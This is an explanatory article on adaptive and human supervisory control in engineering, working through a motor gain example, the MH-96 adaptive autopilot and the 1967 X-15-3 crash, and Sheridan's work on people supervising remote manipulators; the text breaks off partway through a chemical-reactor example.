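# Adaptive control and supervisory control: how a higher loop changes a controller when the plant is imperfectly known

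## How a controller works, and who or what may change it

Control engineers make machines and processes hold a set value or follow a command. They might keep a furnace at 900 degrees, a ship on its heading, or an aircraft at the pitch angle its pilot asks for. They call the machine or process the plant. The controller is the rule that turns measurements and commands into actions on the plant. To design a controller, engineers need a model, which is a set of equations for how the plant responds, and this model is always partly wrong.

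Adaptive control and human supervisory control both deal with this by adding a second loop above the first, which uses information about how control is going to change the controller. An algorithm runs this second loop in adaptive control, and a person runs it in human supervisory control. Adaptive control is the older engineering programme. *Adaptive Control*, a set of Lund University lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, traces it to flight control work that began around 1950.

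Adaptive control and supervisory control make little sense without ordinary feedback, where the controller's action depends on the measured result. A thermostat uses feedback, unlike a heater on a timer. Dahleh and Verghese's MIT course notes, *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*, list the usual reasons for wanting feedback. It reduces the effect of noise and disturbances, improves the tracking of commands, and makes the result depend less on the exact properties of the plant.

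### One plant, one gain

A small example shows, even with a fixed controller, how feedback works and how a design based on a model can fail. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) used it to test adaptive controllers in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

Call the command r, the measured output y, and the controller's action on the plant u. If the plant were an electric motor, r would be the wanted speed, y the measured speed and u the voltage. The designer believes that the speed, left alone, falls at a rate equal to its own size, and that the voltage pushes it up at a rate of twice u:

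dy/dt = −y + 2u

Engineers write s for "the rate of change of", so the same equation becomes (s + 1)y = 2u, or y = [2/(s + 1)]u. The fraction 2/(s + 1), called the plant's transfer function, is a short name for the plant.

The simplest useful controller acts in proportion to the error, u = k(r − y), where the number k is the gain. Putting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y + 2kr

For a constant command, y settles at 2k/(1 + 2k) times r, and any departure from that value shrinks like e^(−(1+2k)t). The coefficient of t in the exponent, −(1 + 2k), is the pole of the closed loop. Departures die out if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive. Every positive k gives a negative pole, and a larger k gives a faster response and a final value closer to the command, so raising the gain has no drawback in this model.

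The real plant has an extra factor:

y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

For slow signals (s near zero) the factor is 1, so a designer who tested the plant only with slow changes would not detect it. The dynamics it represents are ordinary and well behaved. They settle about fifteen times faster than the part in the model, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) described them as "highly damped" in the journal version of the paper. In a motor, they might come from a lag in the amplifier together with a slightly springy shaft.

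With the same controller, the poles are now the values of s that solve (s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458k = 0, which multiplies out to

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

Two of a cubic's three roots may be a complex pair, which represents an oscillation. The pair's real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and its imaginary part gives the frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 of these). The real part is zero on the border between decay and growth, so s = jω there, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency. Substituting jω for s in the equation and setting the imaginary part to zero gives ω² = 259, so ω is about 16.1. Setting the real part to zero gives 229 + 458k = 31 × 259 = 8029, so the gain k is about 17.03. The oscillation dies out below that gain and grows above it.

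Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, found the same stability limit by a different method in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*. The feedback gain in that analysis is 2/ν, where ν is a tuning parameter, and the system reaches the stability limit at ν = 0.117 and a frequency of 16.1 radians per second. The gain there is 17.1, which matches the earlier figure up to rounding.

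| Gain k | Final output for a command of 1 (model) | Pole in the model | Slowest-settling pole or pair in the real loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.57 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | −11 | −3.2 ± 9.6j |
| 10 | 0.95 | −21 | −1.6 ± 13.0j |
| 17.03 | 0.97 | −35 | ±16.1j |
| 20 | 0.98 | −41 | +0.5 ± 17.1j |

The top row shows the feedback gain at which Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations, where the model matches the real loop fairly well. At k = 10 the real loop oscillates for a couple of seconds after each change of command, while in the model it still settles smoothly in a fraction of a second. At k = 20 the real loop's oscillation doubles in size roughly every 1.3 seconds.

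The instability arises because the plant's response to an oscillating input lags behind the input. Engineers measure this lag in degrees of a cycle. At 16.1 radians per second, the modelled part of the plant lags by about 86 degrees and the hidden factor by about 94, for a total of 180 degrees, or half a cycle. By the time the controller's push takes effect, the output has swung the other way, so the push adds to the swing. At this frequency the plant passes on about one seventeenth of the input's amplitude, so a gain of about 17 keeps the swing at a constant size and a higher gain makes it grow. The lag of 2/(s + 1) alone is always less than 90 degrees, which is why no gain looks dangerous in the model.

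### What the designer may not know

The hidden factor is one of several things that can make a plant behave differently from its model, and they need different treatment. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a chapter summary for a textbook on feedback, separates parametric uncertainty from unmodelled dynamics. Under parametric uncertainty, the designer has the right form of equation but not all of the numbers in it. The 2 in 2/(s + 1) might really be 1 or 4. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour that the equations leave out, through ignorance or to keep the model simple. Johansson, in lecture notes from KTH, adds that the missing part often lies at high frequencies, as it does here. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller does not command, such as a gust of wind, a change of load, or electrical hum in a sensor, and it can be present even when the model is perfect.

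Ordinary feedback already handles much of this uncertainty. If the number b in b/(s + 1) could be anywhere from 1 to 4, a designer who assumed b = 2 and set the voltage to r/2 without feedback would get a final speed between half and double the commanded speed. With feedback and k = 5, the final speed is between 0.83 and 0.95 of the commanded speed, an error of 5 to 17 per cent, and the designer doesn't need to find out what b is.

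Closing the loop similarly reduces a constant disturbance. One that would have shifted the output by 1 shifts it by only 1/(1 + 2k), which is 1/21 when k = 10. But the same loop makes a faster disturbance, at 16.1 radians per second, about 2.4 times larger, because at that frequency the feedback pushes in the wrong direction. Feedback also doesn't protect against an inaccurate sensor, since the controller will drive the plant to the wrong value.

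As long as the controller is fixed and the equations are linear, a disturbance can move the output but cannot make a stable loop unstable. Rohrs and colleagues stressed this point because adaptation removes the guarantee. When an algorithm changes k in response to measurements, the whole system becomes nonlinear, and its stability can depend on the commands and disturbances it receives.

Unmodelled dynamics limit how far the gain can be raised. They are harmless while the gain is low at the frequencies where they matter, so designers leave a margin. With k = 5, the gain could rise more than threefold before the loop became unstable. Modelling the missing dynamics would help in this case, but some faster dynamics would always remain unmodelled. Rohrs and colleagues thought it "futile to try to model unmodeled dynamics" and wanted designs to tolerate them instead.

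### Robust control and gain scheduling

If the designer can put bounds on what is unknown, the control system may not need to learn. In robust control, the designer specifies a family of possible plants and looks for one controller that keeps all of them stable (robust stability) and, if possible, within specification (robust performance). By convention, a robust controller is fixed, according to *Uncertainty (in) modelling*, an online course text.

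In the example, with the hidden factor in place, the loop is stable only while b times k is below about 34. If b may be as large as 4, k has to stay below 8.5. But if b turns out to be 1, a gain of 8.5 brings the output to only 0.89 of the command. If the specification requires 0.91, k has to be 10 when b is 1. The loop is unstable at that gain when b is 4, so no fixed gain will work. (An engineer would normally add a term that accumulates the error over time, which removes the final offset. The conflict is then between speed of response and stability.) A robust design has to remain stable for the worst plant in the family, which limits its performance even when the actual plant is an easy one.

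Gain scheduling avoids this problem when a measurable variable correlates well with the changes in the plant's parameters. Bernhardsson and Åström describe measuring that variable and changing the controller's parameters accordingly. On an aircraft, the variables might be altitude and Mach number. In the example, if b rose from 1 to 4 with airspeed, the designer could store a table that lowers k from 10 to 2.5. The product of b and k would stay at 10, well below 34, and the output would reach 0.91 of the command at every airspeed.

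The controller changes during operation, but no person or device checks whether the change was right. The designer did all the learning beforehand, and the schedule works only as well as airspeed predicts b. If ice or damage changes the plant but not the airspeed, the table still returns the old gain. Robust control and gain scheduling seem to be the right first choices where they suffice. Anything more elaborate seems justified only for plants that vary too widely for one fixed controller and in ways that no convenient sensor measures.

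### The higher loop

When a plant is imperfectly known, engineers add a second feedback loop around the first. The inner loop is the fast feedback between the controller and the plant. The higher loop observes the inner loop and changes the controller. To describe a higher loop, one has to specify what it observes, what it may change, how fast it acts, and who or what runs it.

The higher loop can change one of the controller's parameters, such as k. It can also change the controller's structure, for instance by adding a filter, or replace the controller with a different one. Finally, it can change the goal, which in the example means choosing a different r, or no longer tracking r because the motor is overheating.

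| | Adaptive control | Human supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Measured signals, often the gap between the plant's output and that of a reference model (a simulated system with the wanted response) | Displays and alarms, plus whatever else the person can find out |
| May change | Parameters, usually within a structure that the designer chose | Parameters, structure and goal |
| Acts | Continuously, or at every sample | Intermittently |
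| Run by | An algorithm | One or more people |

The right-hand column follows *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop. The report defines supervisory control as an arrangement in which people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied the supervisor's role for decades.

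Supervisory and adaptive control differ more fundamentally in how goals are set than in speed. Sheridan and Hennessy held that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the person must be able to set subgoals. An adaptation law, the equation an adaptive controller uses to update its parameters, does not allow for new goals. It can adjust k so that y follows the reference model more closely, but a designer chose that goal in advance.

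The two loops also suit different kinds of ignorance. A research summary from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes adaptation as online measurement, evaluation and compensation for parametric uncertainty, such as an unknown b. The hidden factor is not a parametric uncertainty, and an algorithm built on the first-order model contains nothing to stop it from raising k past 17. According to the same summary, engineers must have a good understanding of how adaptive systems behave under unmodelled dynamics before adaptive control can succeed in practice. A technician turning k up by hand would probably notice the ringing at 10 and turn it down again, without any theory of the hidden factor. That is an advantage of having a person in the higher loop, but Sheridan and Hennessy warned that supervisory control depends on human decision making and is vulnerable to errors in it.

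If the higher loop changes k slowly, the inner loop has time to settle, and each setting shows its effect before the next change. Much of the mathematical analysis relies on this, including averaging, which Bernhardsson and Åström mention and which assumes that the parameters move slowly. But the definition of adaptive control does not require slow changes, and a designer who wants quick adaptation will be tempted to change k faster. The two loops then act on the same time scale, and an analysis of either one alone no longer describes the system.

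Real products do not always fit a single category. Bernhardsson and Åström distinguish continuous adaptation from automatic tuning, where an algorithm calculates new settings on demand and the controller then keeps them. A person therefore decides when to change the controller, even though the algorithm determines the new settings.

### Four meanings of "supervisory control"

Several groups of engineers use the phrase "supervisory control" for different things, which makes the literature harder to read. Sheridan and others who study people and machines use it for the human activity just described. In process industries it usually means oversight of a whole site. A refinery or water network has many separate controllers, each able to run on its own, and a central system collects their readings and lets operators coordinate them. The common name for such systems, SCADA, stands for supervisory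 control and data acquisition.

Control theorists often use "supervisor" to mean switching logic, an algorithm that monitors a loop and replaces one controller with another when some condition holds. Rohrs and colleagues suggested something close to this in 1985, when they wrote that adaptive controllers might be acceptable with a switch to "known stable backup controllers".

The remaining meaning of "supervisory control" comes from a theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems that move from event to event. Their plant produces a string of events, such as "machine starts", "part finished" and "machine breaks down", rather than a smoothly varying speed or temperature. Events that a supervisor can prevent are called controllable. The supervisor follows the string and disables controllable events to keep the plant within a specification, while leaving it as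 much freedom as possible. It can prevent a machine from starting but not from breaking down, and it cannot make any event happen. The theory doesn't require a human supervisor or a model with uncertain parameters.

From here on, "human supervisory control" means that a person sets goals for, watches and intermittently adjusts a computer that closes the inner loop. An operator at a SCADA screen counts as a human supervisor only if the job includes changing how the loops work, not just reading them. An "automatic supervisor" is an algorithm that selects, limits or replaces controllers by explicit logic, and Ramadge and Wonham's theory is referred to by their names. "Adaptive automation" means shifting tasks between person and machine during operation, as when a computer takes over navigation from an overloaded pilot. Unlike adaptive control, it changes who does the work and may leave the controller's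 equations exactly as they were. The two were confused often enough that Sheridan (2011) devoted much of *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* to distinguishing the terms in its title.

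## Self-adjusting autopilots and the loss of the X-15-3, 1950s to 1967

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine whose higher loop worked without a model. It had four connected units, each with a needle whose position affected the other three. While the needles stayed near the centre, the connections stayed as they were. When a needle strayed too far, a relay moved that unit's switch to another of its 25 settings, whose values came from a table of random numbers. If the new arrangement was also unstable, a needle strayed again and the switch moved on, until the machine reached a stable combination. Ashby called this property ultrastability. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he proposed that animals adapt in much the same way, with the needles representing vital variables that must stay within limits, such as body temperature.

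An ultrastable machine can recover from changes its builder never thought of, because the second loop doesn't depend on why the first one failed. But it searches with no indication of which setting will work. Four switches with 25 settings each allow 390,625 combinations, and the second loop acts only after a vital variable has left its limits. That is acceptable on a workbench, but an aircraft whose autopilot tried a random gain each time it went out of control would soon crash. Flight control engineers wanted a higher loop that could work out whether to raise or lower the gain, preferably before anything went wrong.

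### Why fast aircraft strained a fixed gain

A deflected tail surface pushes on an aircraft in proportion to dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the airspeed. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. The dynamic pressure on it ranged from almost nothing at the top of a high flight to 1,889 pounds per square foot (about 90 kilopascals) at lower altitudes, so the effect of the same tail deflection could vary from negligible to violent within a few minutes.

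The equivalent in the motor example would be for b, the strength of the plant's response, to range from 1 to 100 instead of from 1 to 4. A fixed gain would then have to stay below 0.34, which brings the output to only a quarter of the command when b is 1. Gain scheduling, the obvious remedy, needs a trustworthy measurement of the air, and the X-15 spent part of its flight where there was hardly any air to measure.

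The US Air Force therefore looked for an autopilot that could adjust itself without air data. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), theoretical studies in 1956 led to contracts in 1957 and to test flights on F-94 and F-101 fighters. By 1958 the government considered the idea practical. Enthusiasm was high. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), participants at symposia in the early 1960s compared advanced flight control to a milking stool, with adaptation as one of its three legs.

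### The MIT rule

One group, at MIT, used a reference model, a simulated aircraft that responded to the pilot as the real one should. The higher loop compared the real aircraft's output y with the model's output y_m and adjusted the controller to reduce the difference, e = y − y_m. The group's method for making these adjustments became known as the MIT rule.

Let θ be the adjustable parameter, and measure how badly control is going by half the squared error, e²/2. If θ changes slightly, e²/2 changes at the rate e × ∂e/∂θ, where ∂e/∂θ is the sensitivity of the error to the parameter. To go downhill, the rule moves θ against that slope:

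dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

The designer chooses the positive number γ, the adaptation rate.

Take the motor again, with the modelled plant b/(s + 1) and b unknown but positive. This time the controller is a plain multiplier, u = θr, with no feedback of its own. The reference model is 1/(s + 1), which settles exactly at the command. Then

e = [(bθ − 1)/(s + 1)] r

and the right setting is θ = 1/b. The sensitivity is [b/(s + 1)]r, which equals b times y_m. The designer doesn't know b, but since b is a constant, γ can absorb it:

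dθ/dt = −γ e y_m

θ falls when the motor runs faster than the model and rises when it runs slower. With b = 2, θ should end at 0.5 without anyone having to measure b.

The derivation contains an assumption that is easy to miss. It treats θ as a constant when working out the sensitivity, and then changes θ. That is reasonable only if θ moves slowly compared with the plant. For a constant command, once the reference model has settled at r, the plant and the rule together obey

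s² + s + γbr² = 0

whose roots always have negative real parts. On paper, then, any adaptation rate works for any constant command. With the hidden factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229) put back into the plant, the equation becomes

s(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 229γbr² = 0

and substituting jω for s, as before, puts the border of stability at γbr² = 8.1 and a frequency of 2.7 radians per second. For b = 2, the adaptation is stable only while γr² is below about 4.

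The command enters squared because it acts twice, once when θ multiplies it on the way to the plant and once when y_m multiplies the error in the rule. With γ = 1 and a command of 1, the errors oscillate and halve about every two seconds. With a command of 2 the oscillation barely dies away, and with a command of 3 it doubles every 1.5 seconds. Raising γ to 9 with the command at 1 has the same effect as a command of 3. The plant and the reference model are both stable, and the adaptation is the only feedback, so the instability comes entirely from the higher loop. It appears at 2.7 radians per second, well below the 16 radians per second at which the fixed-gain loop failed. The hidden factor lags by only 20 degrees at this lower frequency, so a designer could easily have dismissed it.

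A pilot's commands vary in size from moment to moment, so an adaptation rate that was safe in tests with small commands could fail in a hard manoeuvre. Adaptation laws with a proof of stability came only later.

### The MH-96

Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96, which flew on the third X-15, also had a reference model, but the model only shaped the pilot's command. The higher loop instead adjusted the controller in response to oscillation.

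When the pilot moved the stick, a simple circuit, the model, calculated the rotation rate that a well-behaved aircraft would produce, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. A gyroscope measured the actual rate. The system multiplied the difference between the two rates by a gain and used the result to move the tail surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft followed the model closely whether the air was thin or thick.

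To keep the gain as high as possible, a second circuit, the gain changer, monitored the system for the first signs of instability. Thompson and Welsh describe how it worked in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter passed only the frequency at which the loop that moved the surfaces would oscillate on the verge of instability. A rectifier turned the filtered signal into a steady voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation, and the gain changer compared this voltage with a fixed reference. Motors raised the gain when the voltage was below the reference and lowered it when the voltage was above. The designers meant the gain to stay close to the critical value, with a small, self-sustaining oscillation (a limit cycle) always present.

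Applied to the motor with u = k(r − y), the same method would raise k to about 17, where ringing at 16 radians per second begins, and hold it there. If b doubled, the ringing would grow until the method halved the gain. The method needs neither b nor the hidden factor, so it handles unmodelled dynamics that the MIT rule does not account for. But it gives up the safety margin that a fixed-gain designer would insist on, and it works only if the filtered signal accurately indicates how close the loop is to instability.

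Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter passes, and each of them drove the gain below its critical value. NASA found in flight that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, though pilots seldom noticed. Gains that were too high were more dangerous than gains that were too low. A large, slow signal could push the electronics to their limits and block the oscillation that indicated critical gain. Because no oscillation reached the gain changer, it raised the gain of a loop that was already unstable. The oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and at that size it sustained itself.

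Engineers had seen similar versions of both problems in ground tests. When they connected flight hardware to the X-15 simulator, play in the mechanical linkages hid the oscillation during re-entry, so the gain stayed at its maximum as the air thickened, and the pilot's controls shook. They slowed the servos to 26 degrees per second, to match the surface actuators, and made the gain drop faster. The MH-96 also used the gain to switch the small rockets that steered the X-15 where the air was too thin for the tail to work. The engineers found that a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain enough to turn these rockets off. Another filter and a more tolerant switching rule fixed this, at least for stick movements.

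### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights, reaching altitudes of up to 354,200 feet. NASA counted only two lasting failures that affected its performance. Technicians found eight other failed components on the ground. These had not affected its performance in flight, partly because when one of two parallel channels failed, the gain of the other rose to compensate.

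In the other two X-15s, the pilot selected from fixed gains on a conventional damper. In the X-15-3 an algorithm set the gain, so the pilots' ratings offer a rare comparison of the two methods. Pilots rated the systems about the same for most of the flight. The fixed-gain system let the damping ratio (a measure of how quickly a swing dies out) vary but kept it above 0.3, while the MH-96 held it at 0.5, and pilots considered both dead steady. They preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its high gain damped out swings before the air loads built up. One X-15 pilot, in an assessment printed with NASA's report, called it "vastly superior" in those phases.

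It is hard to say how much of this was due to adaptation, because the MH-96 also held attitude automatically and put the tail surfaces and the rockets on one stick, and the fixed-gain aircraft had neither feature. Thompson, who had flown the X-15, and Welsh concluded that the adaptive systems did not substantially improve handling. They found one clear advantage on the simulator, where the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable after they had altered its aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it unaided. Limit cycling also occurred with the conventional dampers. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a residual oscillation at high dynamic pressure, mainly in roll.

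The MH-96 also made pilots uneasy because it removed cues they used to judge the state of the aircraft. Lowering the landing gear normally makes an aircraft pitch a little, and losing speed normally makes the nose drop. The MH-96 cancelled both effects because it held whatever rotation rate the stick commanded, not because it was adaptive. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the aircraft felt "completely solid" to the pilot right up to the point of losing control. NASA also describes two flights on which a modest command saturated the system and the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch was using all their movement.

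### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force flew the sixty-fifth flight. The aircraft carried an experiment with a motor-driven probe in a wing-tip pod. Nobody had tested this equipment for high altitude because the rules did not require such tests for items that were not critical to flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence of events to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

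The X-15-3 dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft for nearly three minutes. At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. He switched his main attitude indicator to a seldom-used precision mode and rocked the wings as planned, but banked further than the plan called for. The nose began to drift slowly to the right.

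The noise also reached the gain changer and kept lowering the gain. This would hardly have mattered low in the atmosphere, but near the top of the flight it disarmed the steering rockets, which armed when the average gain passed 90 per cent and disarmed when it fell to 60 per cent. For most of the time outside the atmosphere, the stick that Adams was using controlled little except the tail surfaces, which had almost no effect in the near vacuum. Thompson and Welsh found in the flight recordings that the rockets happened to rearm just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded whenever he had a reason to check it.

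At 10:33:05, just after the aircraft peaked at more than 260,000 feet, Adams changed to a separate left-hand stick that worked the rockets directly. He seems to have read the attitude indicator as though it were in its usual mode, and he steered the nose further off course. By 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways. He reported a spin at 10:34:01. About ten seconds into the spin, the high yaw rate falsely triggered a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope, which switched off the yaw damping.

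Helped by the aircraft's natural stability, Adams came out of the spin after three turns. He was at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. By then the electrical noise had stopped, and the gain was too high instead of too low. The large commands and rotation rates of the spin had masked the oscillation signal, and all the gains had risen to their maximum. As the air thickened, the pitch loop became unstable. From 10:34:37 the tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, leaving Adams no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

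### Two reconstructions

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The heading then drifted, paused near 15 degrees as it had in the real flight, and drifted further. The aircraft left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin, and a limit cycle in the adaptive gain kept the gain changer from correcting itself. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never came out of the spin.

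Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and instead emphasized failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that shaped the pilot's decisions, along with oversights in the design of the displays. Both groups' accounts start with the electrical disturbance and end with the adaptive gain in a limit cycle. In between, Dydek and colleagues see a damaged plant that the controller could not handle, while Orr and colleagues see a largely intact aircraft whose rockets, instruments and pilot were working against one another.

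The records favour the second account. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash were not available, but Thompson and Welsh had published traces of altitude, attitude, tail movement and pitch gain decades earlier. Those traces show the two tail surfaces moving symmetrically in the final dive, which is hard to reconcile with one of them having lost four fifths of its effect. The simulated aircraft's only controls were the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder. It had no steering rockets, so the simulation could not reproduce their disarming. Nor could it reproduce a pilot misreading an instrument, because an automatic loop that corrected altitude and speed replaced the pilot. Dydek and colleagues did show that a large loss of control effectiveness is enough to produce a similar-looking crash in their model.

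The researchers replaced the simulated MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, simulated the same 80 per cent loss, and found that the aircraft completed the flight almost as well as an undamaged one. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) and the 2008 paper both went further, concluding that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception".

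The result does support the narrower claim that a controller of this kind might well have avoided the last oscillation, to which Barshi and colleagues attribute the structural failure. The modern design explicitly allows for surfaces that reach their limits, and saturation drove the real gain to its maximum. But the simulated controller took accurate readings of angle of attack and sideslip, and NASA had noted that the X-15's indications of both were unreliable at high altitude, even without an electrical fault. The new design also had a well-tuned non-adaptive controller underneath, with gains scheduled at ten points along the planned path. The 2008 comparison tests the whole package against the MH-96 but doesn't test that underlying controller on its own, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to adaptation. No inner-loop controller would have corrected the display or told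 Adams where his nose was pointing. The abstract of the journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and describes how events "might have led to" the crash.

Thompson and Welsh thought that a less advanced change, either faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would also have prevented this particular failure. They still did not excuse the adaptive feature, because its purpose was to cope with practical compromises like slow servos and shared surfaces.

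### What the pilot could see

Adams was the only person who could change the controller in flight. He could reduce the gain by hand or disengage the MH-96, but he had poor information about it.

| Event | Pilot's information |
|---|---|
| Electrical noise | Computer and instrument warning lights |
| Pitch and roll dampers drop out for about five seconds | He noticed, reported it and re-engaged them |
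| Low gain disarms the steering rockets | No indication |
| Nose drifts off heading | Attitude indicator, in a mode he rarely used |
| Yaw damping switches off in the spin | No indication |
| Gains reach maximum, pitch loop becomes unstable | No indication of a fault, only violent motion |

Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But at that moment he was trying to finish a precision tracking task with controls that worked only part of the time, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that the gain changer was connected to his difficulties.

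According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board thought vertigo had contributed because it could find no other reason for the pilot to miss the drift. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. The unfamiliar display mode and the workload seem to explain at least as much as vertigo does, though neither explanation can be proved now.

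The control room had better evidence of trouble than Adams did. Its telemetry became erratic at 10:31:07, and the altitude and speed readings disagreed with the radar. One controller noticed unusually large tail movements and told the flight controller that Adams had a control problem. The flight controller kept reassuring Adams, using the words "real good shape" as late as 36 seconds before the spin. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if controllers had called it off when the malfunctions appeared. The radar could track the aircraft's path but not which way its nose pointed, and the board later recommended giving the control room a heading indicator.

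## People as supervisors of automatic controllers, 1967 to 2011

Michael Adams sat a few feet from the controller he was overseeing but could see little of what it was doing. In the year he died, two engineers at MIT considered supervision from much further away. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) discussed mechanical arms that would work on the Moon, or beyond it, at the command of a person on Earth. The manipulators of the time, such as those that handled radioactive material behind a shield, worked over short distances, so an operator could steer every movement. But a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back.

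### Sending goals instead of movements

A delay limits a feedback loop in the same way as the hidden lag in the motor example. If the motor were on the Moon and its controller on Earth, the highest stable gain would fall from 17 to about 0.67, and the motor would settle at little more than half the commanded speed. The delay would cause about 132 of the 180 degrees of lag that make the loop unstable, so a better motor or amplifier would hardly help.

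Unlike a fixed gain, a human operator can adapt to a delay to avoid instability. William Ferrell had suggested that an operator faced with a delay would make a move, wait to see the result, and only then make the next move. This avoids instability because the operator makes no corrections based on old information, but it is slow. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) describes a test of this in the same MIT laboratory. Three people, including McCandlish, used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and fit it into a hole. With no delay, their average times were between 72 and 91 seconds. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, they took between 230 and 287 seconds, and the time rose roughly in proportion to the added delay.

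Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer beside the arm to make limited decisions while a person on Earth supervised it. The inner loop then closes on the Moon, without the delay. The person sends goals, such as "pick up the block", and receives reports.

McCandlish tried a simple version with two of the three people. They could call automatic routines that used simulated touch and load sensors to grasp and lift the block, search for the hole, and lower and release the block. With the 12.8-second delay, the routines cut the average number of commands from about 30 to 20 for one person and from 24 to 16 for the other. The routines did not reliably save time. One person took 207 seconds with all the routines and 210 without them, while the other took 286 seconds with them and 230 without. With no delay, the job took about 50% longer with the routines than without them.

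The two operators still waited after each step to check that a routine had worked, but both found the delayed task much easier with the routines, and one objected when he had to do without them. McCandlish's experiment supports supervisory control mainly as a relief for the operator, though two people are too few to settle much. Hill and Bliss, at Stanford Research Institute, did report an advantage for a more elaborate form of supervisory control, both in direct work and with a three-second delay.

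### The supervisor's cycle

Sheridan (1984) later turned the arrangement into a general scheme in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, which divided the computer in two. The task-interactive computer, near the plant, closes the inner loop. The human-interactive computer, near the person, accepts instructions, displays results and may give advice. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones.

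The gap between the two computers might come from a radio delay, a channel that carries little information, or a person dividing attention among many loops. A person supervising twenty loops in one building sees each only occasionally, much as if it were far away, so the scheme applies to factories and power stations as well as spacecraft.

Sheridan gave the supervisor five main functions:

- Planning means deciding what the computer should do, including any intermediate goals.
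- Teaching means putting the plan into instructions that the computer can carry out.
- Monitoring means watching the automatic operation, noticing when it finishes or fails, and making small adjustments.
- Intervening means breaking into the automatic loop to take over, stop it or give it new instructions.
- Learning means drawing on experience to plan better next time.

Sheridan and Hennessy described feedback among these functions on three time scales. While monitoring, the supervisor may adjust a set point and see the effect almost at once. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, because the computer needs new instructions, and this takes longer. Learning changes the next plan, perhaps weeks later. Their simplest example of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

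Teaching can go wrong even when the computer follows its instructions exactly. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer had instructions to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, which was much steeper. The pilots did not notice the difference, although the cockpit displays contained enough clues to reveal it.

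### What an adaptation law cannot change

Suppose raw material flows continuously into a chemical reactor, where it gives off heat as it reacts. A controller holds the temperature steady by adjusting a valve that lets cooling water into a jacket around the reactor. At the normal feed rate, the reaction releases 60 kilowatts. With the valve wide open, a clean jacket can remove 100 kilowatts, so the valve normally stands about 60 per cent open.

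Scale slowly builds up inside the jacket. By the time it has cut the maximum cooling to 70 kilowatts, the valve is 86 per cent open and each movement of the valve has 0.7 times its original effect. This is a parametric uncertainty, and an adaptation law can handle it by multiplying the controller's gain by about 1.4.

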